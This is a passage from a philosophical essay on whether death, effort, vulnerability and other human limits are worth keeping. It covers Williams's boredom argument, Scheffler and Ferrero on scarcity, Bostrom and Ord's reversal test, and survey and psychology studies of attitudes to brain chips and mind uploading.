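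We also can't learn from studies of humans how much our present limits hold us back. In a 1984 book that Blackford discusses, Jonathan Glover suggested that we might one day reach the limit of our capacity to understand the universe, and that our descendants might then be grateful if we had already decided to raise it. If there is such a limit, everyone psychologists have ever tested has had it, so there is no one without it to compare them with.

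## Do death, effort and vulnerability make human goods possible?

In *The Grasshopper*, Bernard Suits (1978) argues that the rules of every game forbid the easiest ways of reaching its goal, and that players accept these rules because they want to play. A golfer who only wanted to get a ball into a hole could carry it there and drop it in. If a groundsman hid magnets in the holes that pulled in every ball, the golfers would finish sooner, but none of them would have achieved anything.

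The difficulty of golf has a constitutive advantage, meaning that it is part of the good itself, which here is the golfer's achievement. No design could give the golfer that achievement without the difficulty. By contrast, if forgetting merely helped people to think, a better design might give them the same help without it.

Several philosophers think that death, vulnerability or effort makes possible much of what is best in human life. To test such a claim, we can ask whether the good needs that particular limit or only some limit, whether people could choose the limit for themselves, and whether new goods would make up for the loss. These questions are easy to answer for golf but much harder for death. In golf, stronger players can use a longer course, everyone has chosen to play, and anyone who tires of the game can take up sailing.

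### Would an endless life be boring?

In Karel Čapek's play *The Makropulos Case*, Elina Makropulos takes an elixir at 37 and stays that age for three hundred years. By then she finds life dull and empty, so she refuses another dose and dies. Bernard Williams thought she was right, and that anyone who lived long enough would end up in her position. Pereira and Timmerman (2020) set out his argument step by step in *The (un)desirability of immortality*.

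Williams distinguishes conditional desires from categorical ones. People normally want oxygen only because they need it to stay alive, so this desire is conditional and gives them no reason to go on living. A categorical desire does give a reason, as when a woman wants to live so that she can see her children grow up or finish her novel. Williams thinks that over an endless life she would either satisfy each of her categorical desires or lose interest in it. If her character stayed the same, she would run out of things to live for and become intolerably bored. If she acquired completely new desires, she would escape boredom but become so unlike her present self that she has no reason now to want that future.

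John Martin Fischer objects that Williams holds immortal lives to a higher standard than ordinary ones, which contain plenty of boredom and are still worth living. In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, Gorman defends Williams. He argues that the boredom Williams worries about is an emotional reaction to having nothing left to live for, rather than everyday boredom, and that mortals usually die before they reach that state.

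Fischer also replies more directly by distinguishing pleasures that exhaust themselves from repeatable ones. Climbing Everest once may be enough for anybody, but a favourite song keeps its appeal if we don't play it all day. According to a summary of his 1994 article on the blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), Fischer sees no reason why suitably spaced pleasures should ever run out. Shelly Kagan, who is less hopeful, imagines someone who has seen billions of great works of art and finds that even the ones she hasn't seen can no longer engage her afresh. Fischer and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin think it would be absurd to say this about close friendships.

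Williams could answer that pleasures like these make a week pleasant without giving anyone a reason to want to live another century. But many contented old people live mainly for their garden, their friends and their dinner, and we don't usually think they have run out of reasons to live. If the woman of forty wants to be alive next Thursday to play chess, her desire is categorical, no matter how many Thursdays she has already had.

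Forgetting may be more useful for avoiding boredom in an endless life than it is for clear thinking. Christopher Belshaw points out that the twentieth performance of *Hamlet* bores us only if we remember the other nineteen. Roy Perrett finds the idea of an immortal who keeps forgetting her progress "nauseating". It would be grim to discover the same proof every thousand years and believe each time that it was new, but rereading a half-forgotten novel once a century seems harmless.

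The other half of Williams's dilemma concerns a person who changes. Jeff McMahan imagines a twenty-year-old whose illness will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more happy years, but she would come to hate the sports she likes, lose touch with her closest friends and take up projects that now seem bizarre to her. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse, which suggests that people care about more than survival.

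However, the treatment changes her suddenly, whereas an immortal could change slowly. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a long life to a rope whose threads overlap, though none runs the whole length. But as Marya Schechtman had already pointed out, a person can lose her identity slowly as well as quickly. David Benatar's objection to Williams is harder to answer. A small child clearly has reason to want to grow up, even though she has hardly any of the desires she will have at forty and some of them would baffle her. If completely new desires took away the reason to go on living, she would have no reason to want to grow up.

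Williams also needs to show that a person with a fixed character must run out of things to live for. Gorman reconstructs this step by assuming that a person could pursue only finitely many desires and would exhaust each in a finite time. Even if that is true, the number of desires could be enormous. Elina ran out of things to live for after three hundred years only because Čapek wrote her that way, so her case is no evidence of how the woman of forty would feel after a thousand.

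Gorman concludes, less strongly than Williams, that some people may have the psychology to enjoy an endless life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them, because they could find out only by living far longer than anyone has. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing an endless life is also a gamble, since it risks missing an infinite amount of good.

The gamble is worse if a person can't stop. Elina could, because the elixir wore off and she had to decide whether to take more. Someone in her position risks a dull stretch at the end of a long life rather than an eternity of boredom. Williams's argument is therefore a good one against an endless life with no way out, but it gives little reason to prefer eighty years to a thousand.

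### Does valuing need a deadline?

Samuel Scheffler's objection would apply even to an immortal who was never bored. He argues that people can value things as they do only because their time is limited, and that "an eternal life would, in a sense, be no life at all". Ferrero (2015) quotes him at length in *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality* before disagreeing with him. Scheffler says that a life has stages, each with its own tasks and rewards, and that ideas such as danger, illness and safety get much of their meaning from the fact that we can die. He also says that people have to decide what matters most because they can't do everything. Immortals would not need priorities, he argues, so it is unclear whether values would guide them at all.

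Scheffler thinks people can value things only if their time is moderately scarce. The Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* compares this to John Rawls's view that questions of justice arise only where resources are moderately scarce. If food were unlimited, nobody would need rules for sharing it.

Ferrero accepts that valuing requires scarce opportunities but denies that it requires death. He pictures a life as a walk through a garden of forking paths, where taking one path can close others for good. Suppose a mother has to choose between her daughter's first school play and the final of a chess tournament on the same evening. Even if she and her daughter live forever, there will be only one first school play. She has to decide which event matters more to her, and she can't get back the one she gives up.

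He makes similar points about Scheffler's other claims. An immortal could still suffer pain, disappointment and betrayal, and need comfort from a friend. Someone could coherently want to reach maturity and stay there. A life also doesn't need an ending to make sense, because a story can resolve its conflicts and carry on, as some music resolves repeatedly without stopping.

Aaron Smuts suspects that immortals would still put everything off, because they would risk nothing by waiting. He thinks that in infinite time everything that can happen will happen again and again, so even someone who missed the chance to discover calculus would get another once everyone had forgotten it. But infinite time does not guarantee repetition, since someone who counted upwards from one for ever would never say "seven" twice. Pereira and Timmerman add that being the first to discover something is different from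 merely believing that one is, and that people tend to want good things soon even when they would lose nothing by waiting.

They also report a distinction that matters more in practice, between truly immortal people, who cannot die, and medically immortal people, who are safe from disease and ageing but could still be killed by a falling tree. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point out that medically immortal people could never assume they would have another chance, so they would have some reason to hurry.

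According to Blackford, Niko Kolodny suggests that we might prefer an endless life to a human one, even if no endless life could be human. Kolodny still seems to concede that we couldn't choose an endless life based on our present values. Blackford thinks this concedes too much, because people may already want much longer lives.

Kolodny's suggestion is a good reply to anyone who thinks that "it wouldn't be human" settles the matter. But if Scheffler were right that an immortal could not value anything, there would be no reason to prefer the endless life. So Kolodny needs either to identify new goods or to give an argument like Ferrero's that many of the old ones would survive.

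The woman of forty could accept everything Scheffler says and still take the drugs, because her thousand years would end. In a piece for the technology ethics institute IEET outlining Scheffler's argument, John Danaher notes that people in this debate often talk past each other because they mean different things by an "immortal life". Anyone using Scheffler's argument against her would have to show that time would not be even moderately scarce in a thousand-year life. She would have more second chances. She could work as a doctor for a century and then train as an architect, so her first choice of career would matter less, which she might welcome. But she would still have to decide whom to marry and which evenings to spend with her children while they were small.

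### Would a longer life be a more frightened one?

In the abstract of *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler holds that it is reasonable to fear death, even though we need to die to stay confident that our activities are worthwhile. According to Blackford, Agar worries that very long lives would make the fear worse.

The obvious reason to think so is that people with longer lives have more to lose. For a rough calculation, suppose the drugs protect the woman from disease and ageing for a thousand years, but accidents and violence still kill one person in a thousand each year. She would have about a 37% chance of surviving the full thousand years, and her average remaining lifespan would be about 630 years. Suppose also that driving to the chess club and back carries a one-in-a-million risk of death.

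| | With 40 years left | With the drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of life from one trip | 21 minutes | 5½ hours |
| Chance that weekly trips kill her, if she keeps them up to the end | 0.2% over 40 years | 5% over 1,000 years |

These numbers give Agar's worry some support. Five and a half hours of expected life is a lot to lose for an evening of chess, and a 5% chance of eventually dying on the way there is serious. She would have good reason to buy a safer car or move closer to the club. But each trip shortens the life she can expect by only a millionth, the same fraction as for someone with forty years left. She has reason to be more cautious than her friends only if she cares about the number of hours she loses rather than the fraction.

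Neither way of counting shows that she would be terrified. Twenty-year-olds have far more years to lose than eighty-year-olds, yet they aren't known for being cautious. That may be because they don't think about death, and a person with centuries to think about it might do so more often. Nobody has lived long enough for us to find out. Still, reasonable caution is different from dread, and people who can slow their ageing might also learn to treat a crippling fear.

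Agar's worry is also hard to combine with Williams's. On Williams's account, death is a misfortune because it frustrates categorical desires, so a person who has run out of them has little reason to fear it. A very long life might be frightening while she still had much to live for and boring once she didn't, but the two objections can't both fully apply at the same time. And if death frightens her more because her life contains more good, that fear is a poor reason to refuse the extra years, just as the risk of theft is a poor reason to refuse to own a good painting.

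### Courage, love and the chance of loss

Martha Nussbaum (1990) begins *Transcending Humanity* with Odysseus. The goddess Calypso offers to make him immortal and ageless if he stays with her, but he chooses to go home to Penelope, who will grow old. Nussbaum argues that we can understand his choice because much of what we admire in human beings makes sense only for creatures who can lose things. The gods do not need courage, because nothing can seriously harm them. The love between two people who need each other and face risks together is also different from anything the gods have. Nussbaum does not object to people trying to become better, but she wants them to do it within human life instead of leaving it behind.

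At that time she thought death was essential to many human values. Ferrero notes that she later gave up this view, and Pereira and Timmerman no longer count her among the strict critics of immortality. The change makes sense, because most of her examples depend on vulnerability rather than death. An immortal woman could still be brave in reporting her employer's crimes, for example, because she could lose her job and her friends.

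A few goods do need death itself. Martin Hägglund, quoted in Love of All Wisdom's *Would eternal life be meaningless* (2021), says that someone whose life could never end could never sacrifice it for something that mattered more to her. He is right, and no new good would be quite the same as that sacrifice. (The blog objects to his larger claim that an endless life would lack purpose, since eating and drinking would still be pleasant.) But those who die for others would almost always have preferred that nobody needed saving. Courage is a good response to danger, but this doesn't make the danger good, just as a town that no longer had fires would be mad to start some to get its heroic firefighters back.

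Love is a better example for Nussbaum, because we don't value it only as a response to something bad. Anyone who loves a person is open to being hurt, and a treatment that made the woman unable to grieve for her husband would probably have damaged her love for him too. But that shows only that love involves being *disposed* to grieve, not that there must be a real chance of loss. If a doctor told a mother that her son was now immune to every disease, she would not love him any less.

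Suppose instead that nothing could harm or disappoint him, and that nothing she did could make his life better. She might still delight in him, but she could no longer look after him. People show love largely by helping, so she would lose something even if he didn't. This seems to be the most convincing part of Nussbaum's case. It requires people to need each other in some ways, but those needs don't have to come from illness or death.

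Enhancement is unlikely to remove every such need. In *Bioscience and the Good Life*, Brassington (2013) distinguishes what is impossible so far, such as immunity from cancer, from what is beyond human possibility altogether, such as immunity from bad luck. A thousand-year-old could still need her friends to console her because she fell in love with someone who didn't love her, or devoted a century to a theory that turned out to be false.

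Preserving vulnerability by choosing more of it for other people would be a mistake. An adult may take up mountaineering partly because she values the danger, but she would be wrong to withhold a vaccine from her son so that he can learn courage or so that she can nurse him.

### Effort, talent and having little to do

In *The Case against Perfection*, Michael Sandel (2007) argues that enhancement threatens "giftedness", the fact that our talents are not wholly our own doing, more than it threatens effort. Nobody believes that a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves more acclaim. Sandel fears that if people could design themselves and their children, they would lose their humility, take on too much responsibility for how everyone turned out, and feel less solidarity with the unlucky. Successful people who know they have been lucky have a reason to share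 what they have, but if they thought they were entirely self-made, they might decide that the poor were defective.

This is a plausible warning about how people might behave, but it doesn't show that humility depends on the genetic lottery. A girl whose parents chose her genes did not choose them herself, so she has as little right to boast about her talent as Jordan has. She may also have been lucky in her parents, her teachers and the country she grew up in. Solidarity depends on people recognising that luck affects their lives, and they could still do so after medicine had removed some of the worst luck. The lottery also leaves some children seriously ill, which is a great harm to accept for the sake of keeping healthy children modest.

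Sandel's point is stronger when applied to parents. A father who has specified his son's abilities may find it harder to welcome a boy who wants to use them differently. Parents could limit their control, for instance by preventing diseases and leaving talents to chance. But that takes more restraint when other parents are selecting their children's talents, so the limit might last only if many families adopted it together.

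In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if their effort were no longer needed because artificial intelligence and other technologies could do everything better. Besides losing paid work, people would have no practical reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if they could acquire knowledge directly. Machines might even be better at much of what parents do. Bostrom thinks such a life could still contain great pleasure, rich experience and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as players do when they agree to the rules of a game.

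In Suits's Utopia, where nobody needs anything, a carpenter who goes on building houses is playing a game, because he could have had the houses without the work. But Suits also has his character, the Grasshopper, imagine people deciding that their lives would not be worth living if they were only playing games.

Not everyone would feel this way. Runners know a bus would get them to the finish sooner, but they still care a great deal about their times. Higher ability needn't end effort either, since a mind that found algebra obvious could struggle with harder mathematics, at least until it ran out of problems. Achievements of this kind require some difficulty relative to people's abilities, but people can choose that difficulty.

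Choosing to make a task harder works only when the result doesn't matter too much. A surgeon who operated blindfolded to make her success more of an achievement would be a criminal. If a machine could operate better, she ought to let it, and she would then lose the knowledge that her patient lived because of her skill, which no game could replace. She would be right to mourn this, but she should not ask her patients to accept more risk so that she could go on being useful.

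Some purposes would remain even if machines did everything better, because people sometimes care who does something and not just how well it is done. Bostrom allows for purposes that come from our ties to each other. Suppose a woman's friend is ill, and a machine would be more patient and tell better jokes. If the friend wants to see *her*, the machine can't take her place. She has a reason to visit without inventing an obstacle to keep herself busy, and her friend doesn't have to be dying. But this purpose lasts only as long as people keep caring about one person more than another, so anyone who redesigned human minds for a life of leisure would have good reason to keep that trait.

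## Is the attachment to human limits a bias?

People who want to keep death, envy or forgetting can usually find an argument for it, but they often wanted to keep them before they had the argument. Suppose the woman of forty reads the replies to Williams and Scheffler, agrees with most of them, and remains as attached to an ordinary human lifespan as before. Her friends may say she is just being sentimental.

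### When is an attachment merely sentimental?

An attachment is sentimental in the bad sense if it rests on a false belief, comes from familiarity alone, or would not survive reflection. Feeling alone doesn't make it sentimental in that sense, because every attachment involves feeling. A widower who keeps his wife's reading glasses knows that they are ordinary glasses, and there is nothing wrong with his valuing them because they were hers.

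If a man treasures a pair of glasses because of who he thinks owned them, he loses that reason when he learns they were the lodger's. Attachments to human limits can rest on similar mistakes. Someone may oppose a thousand-year life because she pictures nine hundred years in a nursing home. If she changes her mind on learning that the life-extending drugs would also keep her healthy, she was objecting to frailty rather than to a long life.

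Familiarity alone is harder to recognise, because long acquaintance can also create something valuable. Two friends of thirty years share jokes and memories, and owe each other favours. A man who has driven the same slow route to work for thirty years may have only a habit, though he too would resist changing it. The woman could find out whether her attachment to envy is like the friendship or the route by asking what the years have added. Perhaps her envy helped her to understand and forgive her sister. But if she would have been just as attached to any other fault she happened to have, her attachment is probably due to familiarity alone.

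An attachment can survive reflection even if the person who has it can't prove that it is justified. Hardly anyone could prove that they ought to love their children. An attachment survives if the person still feels it after learning the relevant facts, imagining the alternative in detail, and considering how they would feel if they had grown up with the alternative. This is difficult to do honestly, and people are bad at noticing how much they favour whatever they already have.

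### Mugs, chocolate and power cuts

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They describe an experiment in which students received, at random, either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, so about half should have preferred the other gift. But when the students were allowed to swap, about 90% kept what they had.

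This needn't have been irrational. The students may have grown fond of their mugs in a few minutes, and if someone likes her mug, she has a reason to keep it. Bostrom and Ord accept this explanation, but they think it works less well for a study of electricity customers in California. Some customers had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price:

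| | Chose the service they already had | Chose the other group's service |
|---|---|---|
| Customers with a reliable supply | 60.2% | 5.7% |
| Customers with an unreliable supply | 58.3% | 5.8% |

So many people are unlikely to have come to like power cuts. Some may have bought torches and gas cookers, which would make an unreliable supply less of a nuisance, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

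People may be attached to human limits partly because losses affect them more than gains of the same size. Almost any change brings both, so people who give losses extra weight will tend to reject changes that would have been good for them. People also tend to overestimate how long their feelings about a future event will last. Someone who gave up envy might miss it for a month and then rarely think about it.

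Liking a mug one owns is a good reason to keep it, and liking a trait one has, such as envy, may be a good reason to keep that too. But such preferences are poor evidence that enhancement would be bad for society, which is a claim about its consequences.

### The reversal test

Suppose scientists can raise everyone's intelligence safely and cheaply. Critics predict that cleverer people would be bored more easily, compete more fiercely and invent worse weapons, so they think the change would do more harm than good. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be better to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Most would say no, so they believe that any small change in intelligence, up or down, would make things worse.

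The critics are claiming that society would be worse off if average intelligence were either higher or lower, which would make the present level a local optimum. But at most levels, a change in one direction would improve things, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution and history had left us exactly at an optimum. The reversal test therefore requires people who reject a change in both directions to explain why the present level is the best one nearby. If they can't, we should suspect status quo bias.

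Having one reason against raising intelligence and another against lowering it doesn't show that the current level is best. A critic may say that cleverer people would build more dangerous weapons and that duller people would make worse doctors. If so, a small rise in intelligence would bring more dangerous weapons but better doctors, and a small fall would do the opposite. Unless the two effects happen to balance exactly at the current level, one of these changes would be an improvement overall.

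Michael Sandel, for example, passes the test easily. He opposes genetic enhancement partly because it would give parents more control over their children, but he seems to think that parents already have too much control, so he isn't defending the present level. The President's Council on Bioethics did worse. It suggested that a much longer life might be worth less, and even wondered whether people already live too long, but said that it would not wish for shorter lives. It also denied that the present lifespan is ideal, and Bostrom and Ord complain that it dropped the subject there.

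### Good answers to the test

One legitimate way to defend the present level of a human trait is to argue that evolution has already found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord think this argument fails for intelligence, partly because plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced the disadvantages of bigger brains, as Bostrom and Sandberg also pointed out.

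Another answer is that the change itself would cost too much. The metric system is better than feet and pounds, but the United States might still be right not to switch. If everyone grew four inches taller, we would have to replace a lot of doors, cars and trousers for no obvious benefit. A rise in intelligence would also bring costs, such as rewriting school curricula. But schools rewrite their curricula anyway, and society would pay these costs once and keep the benefits permanently.

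A critic can also appeal to risk if the possible losses are much larger than the possible gains. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty includes the chance of unexpected benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our small-brained ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen science or even understood what poetry was. This is a good reply to anyone who counts only the dangers, but the example is less neutral than it looks, because we are products of that change and so are likely to approve of it. Bostrom and Ord add that greater intelligence could protect us from other dangers, such as pandemics. However, it might also help people start a pandemic deliberately.

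Some philosophers think that we have moral reason to benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, but not to create better-off people in their place. They can therefore deny that we ought to create cleverer children for those children's own sake. Their view gives less support to refusing a moderate enhancement for people who are already alive. Nobody would want to become slightly less intelligent, for example by eating lead paint, and if a small loss would be bad for us, it naturally seems that a small gain would be good.

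Fairness may be the most common worry. If only rich people could afford the treatment, it would make an unequal society more unequal. Bostrom and Ord ask whether slight brain damage to the rich would therefore be an improvement. Most people who worry about inequality would say no, so they seem to value ability as well as equality. But they can reply that they want less inequality, provided that nobody has to be damaged to get it, so on that question they aren't defending the status quo. They object to selling the treatment only to the rich, and Bostrom and Ord agree that it would be better to offer it through public health care at a price people can afford.

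### What the test can't reach

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes than for small ones, because the best value is more likely to lie inside a wide range. The woman could consistently think that eighty years is too short and a thousand too long, but then she should be interested in a smaller dose of the drugs. If she also turns down ten extra healthy years, and wouldn't want ten fewer, she needs to explain why eighty is better than either.

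The test also works only for things that people can have more or less of. Envy meets this condition, although removing all of it at once, as the treatment would, is a large change. Uploading doesn't, because becoming an upload wouldn't give the woman more of anything she has now, and there is no opposite procedure for her to consider. She could instead imagine that people had always run on computers and that a clinic was offering to move them into aging bodies. If she would refuse that offer too, she may prefer a body only because she already has one.

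Some people object to the method of an enhancement rather than its result. A man might refuse both a pill that would make him kinder and one that would make him less kind, without thinking that he is already exactly kind enough. He may hope to become kinder by looking after his father, and not want a pill to do it for him. To apply the test fairly, we have to ask whether he would welcome the same change if it came about in a way he didn't object to.

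### The poisoned water

Transition costs and risks are hard to weigh, so people can easily exaggerate them to justify what they already wanted to believe. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test to deal with this. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Nobody can remove it, and there is no other water. Fortunately, a safe gene therapy can permanently raise people's intelligence by just enough to make up for the damage. Many years later, the chemical begins to disappear. If average intelligence starts at 100 on some scale and the chemical lowers it by 10, the story goes like this:

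| | Effect of the poison | Effect of the therapy | Average intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| The poison arrives | −10 | 0 | 90 |
| Everyone has the therapy | −10 | +10 | 100 |
| The poison disappears | 0 | +10 | 110 |

Almost everyone would agree to the therapy when the poison arrived. When the poison disappears, average intelligence will rise to 110, higher than it was before the poison, unless people do something to prevent it. Putting more poison in the water to keep the average at 100 seems absurd. If it is good to let the average rise to 110, it should also be good to raise it to 110 by giving people the therapy when there has never been any poison.

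The story works because it separates two things we normally mean by keeping the status quo, which are keeping intelligence at its present level and not interfering. Before the accident, someone who opposes enhancement can have both. When the poison disappears, she has to choose, and hardly anyone chooses to keep intelligence at its old level. The rise to 110 would also bring most of the drawbacks and dangers people fear from enhancement, such as new curricula and cleverer criminals. Anyone who would accept the rise in the story has apparently decided that its benefits outweigh them.

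There are two reasons to be careful with this conclusion. First, poisoning the water supply would be a terrible thing to do, so our horror at the idea may have little to do with whether life is better at 110. Bostrom and Ord mean the question to be only about consequences, but other considerations are hard to ignore. Second, by the time the poison disappears, the whole population has lived with the therapy for many years and knows that it is safe. People who have never had the therapy don't know this and could reasonably want a long trial before everyone took it. Neither reason supports the critics' claim that a cleverer population would be a bad thing.

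### Is Cohen the target?

Cohen's conservatism favours keeping a valuable thing even when something better could replace it. This seems to be the kind of preference the reversal test should catch. A follower of Cohen would prefer our present nature to the alternatives on both sides because it is the one we have. But Bostrom and Ord count a preference for the status quo as a bias only if it is inappropriate, and Cohen and his critics disagree about whether this one is. Cohen thinks that we sometimes have reason to refuse an improvement, and he doesn't claim that our present nature is optimal or that enhancement would make things worse.

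This exempts Cohen from the simple test, but it doesn't help most opponents of enhancement. Someone who predicts that cleverer people would destroy the world is making a claim about consequences, and she can't defend it by saying that existing things deserve extra weight.

The poisoned water is more awkward for Cohen. In the story, average intelligence has been 100 for nearly all of the time before the poison disappears, so a conservative who wanted to preserve that level would have some reason to keep the poison in the water. He could reply that the benefits of being cleverer outweigh this reason, as Cohen allowed they might, but there seems to be no reason to keep the poison in the first place.

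He would do better to say that he never cared about the level of human intelligence. He wants to preserve people, their friendships and their way of life, and these can survive a modest rise in intelligence. That position is believable, but it means he never had a conservative objection to modest enhancement. His view still applies to an enhancement that would end something people have good reason to care about, such as the plan to build children who never care more for one person than for another. People can object to that plan without thinking that human beings are at an optimum.

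### Are people attached to the limits themselves?

Surveys give some idea of what ordinary people object to. *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities* (Funk, Kennedy and Sciupac, 2016) reports a survey of 4,726 American adults. Two-thirds would not want a brain chip that improved their concentration and thinking. Asked about synthetic blood that made people stronger and faster, 47% thought it would be appropriate if it brought people up to their own peak, but only 28% thought so if it took them far above any known human.

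That could be status quo bias, since people were happier with a level they already knew. But they also worried about other effects of dramatic enhancements. For example, 73% expected brain chips to increase inequality because only the wealthy would have them at first, and 63% thought that people with synthetic blood would feel superior to everyone else. Some of those who wanted to stay within the human range may have been concerned about how enhancements would affect other people.

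Pew Research Center's later survey, *AI and Human Enhancement*, suggests that many people dislike the method more than the result. It found that 78% of Americans would not want a brain chip to help them process information, and 56% thought widespread use would be bad for society, while 13% thought it would be good. But 47% said they would be excited about faster and more accurate thinking when Pew asked about it without mentioning a chip. More than half said chips would be more acceptable if people could turn off the effects or have them put in without surgery. Someone attached to her present speed of thought for its own sake would have no reason to care about the surgery.

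In the same survey, 64% favoured using chips to treat the mental decline that comes with age. Many Americans are therefore willing to use a brain implant to make up for a loss but not to improve on their original abilities. This is like accepting the therapy when the poison arrives and refusing it when there is no poison. It isn't necessarily inconsistent, because someone who is losing their memory needs help more urgently than a healthy person who wants a better memory. The surveys don't show how many of these people would change their minds after hearing about the poisoned water.

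The share of Americans who didn't want a brain chip was 66% in 2016 and 78% in the later survey, but the questions were worded differently, so the increase doesn't show that Americans have become more hostile to brain chips. Becker's Hospital Review's *Public remains wary about brain chips, other biotechnology* says the later survey questioned 10,260 adults in November 2021, so its figures may be out of date. Opinions on technology can change a lot in five years. Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, though those figures don't measure current views on enhancing people.

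In 2021, 81% of highly religious Americans said that brain chips would be meddling with nature and cross a line, compared with 50% of the least religious. A believer who thinks that God set limits for human beings has a reason to object besides being used to those limits. How good that reason is depends on her grounds for believing in such a God and for thinking that he would mind people exceeding the limits.

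### Changing who you are

Other research suggests that people are more protective of some traits than others. In *Preferences for psychological enhancements*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) ran four studies asking young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. People were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), they rated reflexes and rote memory as the least fundamental traits and empathy and kindness as the most. Their most common worry was that they would no longer be authentic.

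These people accepted better reflexes but refused more kindness, even though more kindness would do everyone else more good. They were quite willing to change traits that they thought of as less central, so they weren't defending the status quo in general. They wanted to go on being themselves, which is reasonable, but that reason applies mainly to their own lives, because their future children don't yet have a self to protect.

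However, the reluctance was easy to remove. When an advertising slogan described a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self rather than enhancing it, people became more interested and no longer preferred to change less fundamental traits. If a slogan can do this, the reluctance may not have been very well considered. But the slogan may have changed what people thought the drug would do. A shy man could sensibly refuse a drug that gave him a new personality and accept one that let him say what he had always wanted to say. He would need better evidence than the manufacturer's slogan to know which of these the drug did.

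### Disgust and the uploaded scientist

Psychologists have also studied attitudes to uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with a total of 952 participants. In the original story, a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that replace his brain cells one by one and copy each cell's activity to a computer. When the machines finish, they shut down, his body falls limp, and he then wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated his behaviour on several seven-point scales, including whether it was irresponsible and whether it should be illegal.

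The researchers began with 268 Americans recruited online. Religious people and those who cared more about moral purity, which includes valuing chastity, condemned the scientist more. Science fiction fans condemned him less. Next, 160 visitors to a public library in Finland each read one of four versions, in which the scientist moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. Laakasuo and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions and concluded that people object to the transfer itself. With only about forty people reading each version, though, they could easily have missed a modest difference. Religion made no difference in Finland once they accounted for other moral attitudes.

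In a further study of 221 library visitors, the scientist in the story swallowed a capsule instead, in case the needle had put people off. It made no significant difference whether his heart stopped or kept beating, or whether the story described how he felt afterwards. But people who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, such as overhearing strangers having sex, were more likely to condemn him. Disgust at germs and dirt had no such effect.

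An online survey of 303 Finnish students gave the same result for sexual disgust. Each extra point on the seven-point disgust scale went with about 0.17 of a point less approval, so the most easily disgusted students would be about one point less approving than the least easily disgusted, other things being equal. Sexual disgust, purity and science fiction together accounted for only about 9% of the variation in approval. Participants also didn't find the story especially revolting, on average rating the scientist's actions below three out of seven for how disgusting or dirty they were.

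Laakasuo doesn't know why sexual disgust should matter, though he says in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (2021) that his group has repeated the result "over and over again". Repeated findings by one group are more convincing than a single finding, but less convincing than an independent replication.

### When does a cause discredit an attitude?

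People who condemn uploading may do so out of squeamishness, but that alone would not discredit their view, because correct attitudes have causes too. The cause of an attitude discredits it only if it is unrelated to what would make the attitude right. If a man thinks it is raining because he sees wet umbrellas, knowing this gives us more reason to trust his belief. If he thinks so because a fortune-teller told him, we should ignore his belief, although it may still be raining.

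Sexual disgust looks more like the fortune-teller example than the umbrella example, because whether someone minds overhearing strangers has no obvious connection with whether the scientist harmed anyone. If the woman discovered that her disapproval of her neighbour came entirely from such disgust, she should stop relying on that disapproval.

But she couldn't discover that from these studies, which describe small average differences between people and don't show why any particular person disapproves. The experiments that changed the story had no significant effect, so the evidence about disgust comes from correlations. People who are easily disgusted may also have a stronger sense that a person's body is part of who they are, and that would be relevant to uploading. Until someone can explain the connection, it is too early to call it irrelevant.

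Many people believe that some acts are degrading even if they harm nobody. A critic may be right that this concern for purity has nothing to do with morality, but the psychologists' results can't settle that disagreement. She has to show on other grounds that purity doesn't matter before she can use the results to dismiss anyone's attitude.

Science fiction could improve people's judgement about future minds or bias it. A reader who has followed an uploaded character through three novels may have noticed possibilities that other people missed, or she may simply have got used to the idea. People who already like such ideas may also choose to read about them. Familiarity doesn't always make people more favourable. Pew Research Center found that among Americans who knew a lot about the algorithms that social media companies use to detect false information, 47% thought them a bad idea and 40%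 a good one.

### Enthusiasts have causes too

Bostrom and Ord mention that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias in favour of the new, but their own test wouldn't detect this bias. Someone who wants more of everything says that an increase would be good and a decrease bad, so she passes without having to explain anything. We can test for the bias by changing which option is new. Suppose an enthusiast wants an implant that would let her switch off sadness. She can imagine that everyone has always had this switch, and that a company has just invented a way to live without it and feel things more deeply. If living without the switch now excites her more, she is probably attracted to whatever is new.

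Her enthusiasm could also rest on a false belief, such as that smarter people are always happier. And if people overestimate how long their feelings will last, she will overestimate how long a perfect memory would thrill her, just as others overestimate how long they would miss forgetting.

In their American study, Laakasuo and colleagues tested whether people support uploading because they are more rational. People who enjoyed careful thinking did approve of uploading more, but the difference disappeared once the researchers took concern for purity into account. They suggest that supporters may be less easily disgusted rather than more rational. This doesn't favor either side, since neither disgust nor a lack of it is an argument about uploading.

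*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, 2021) reports that people are more likely to approve of mind uploading if they score highly on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. This would be a reason to distrust their approval if it came from not caring who got hurt. But selfish people can be right about a technology, as squeamish people can, and most supporters may be neither selfish nor manipulative.

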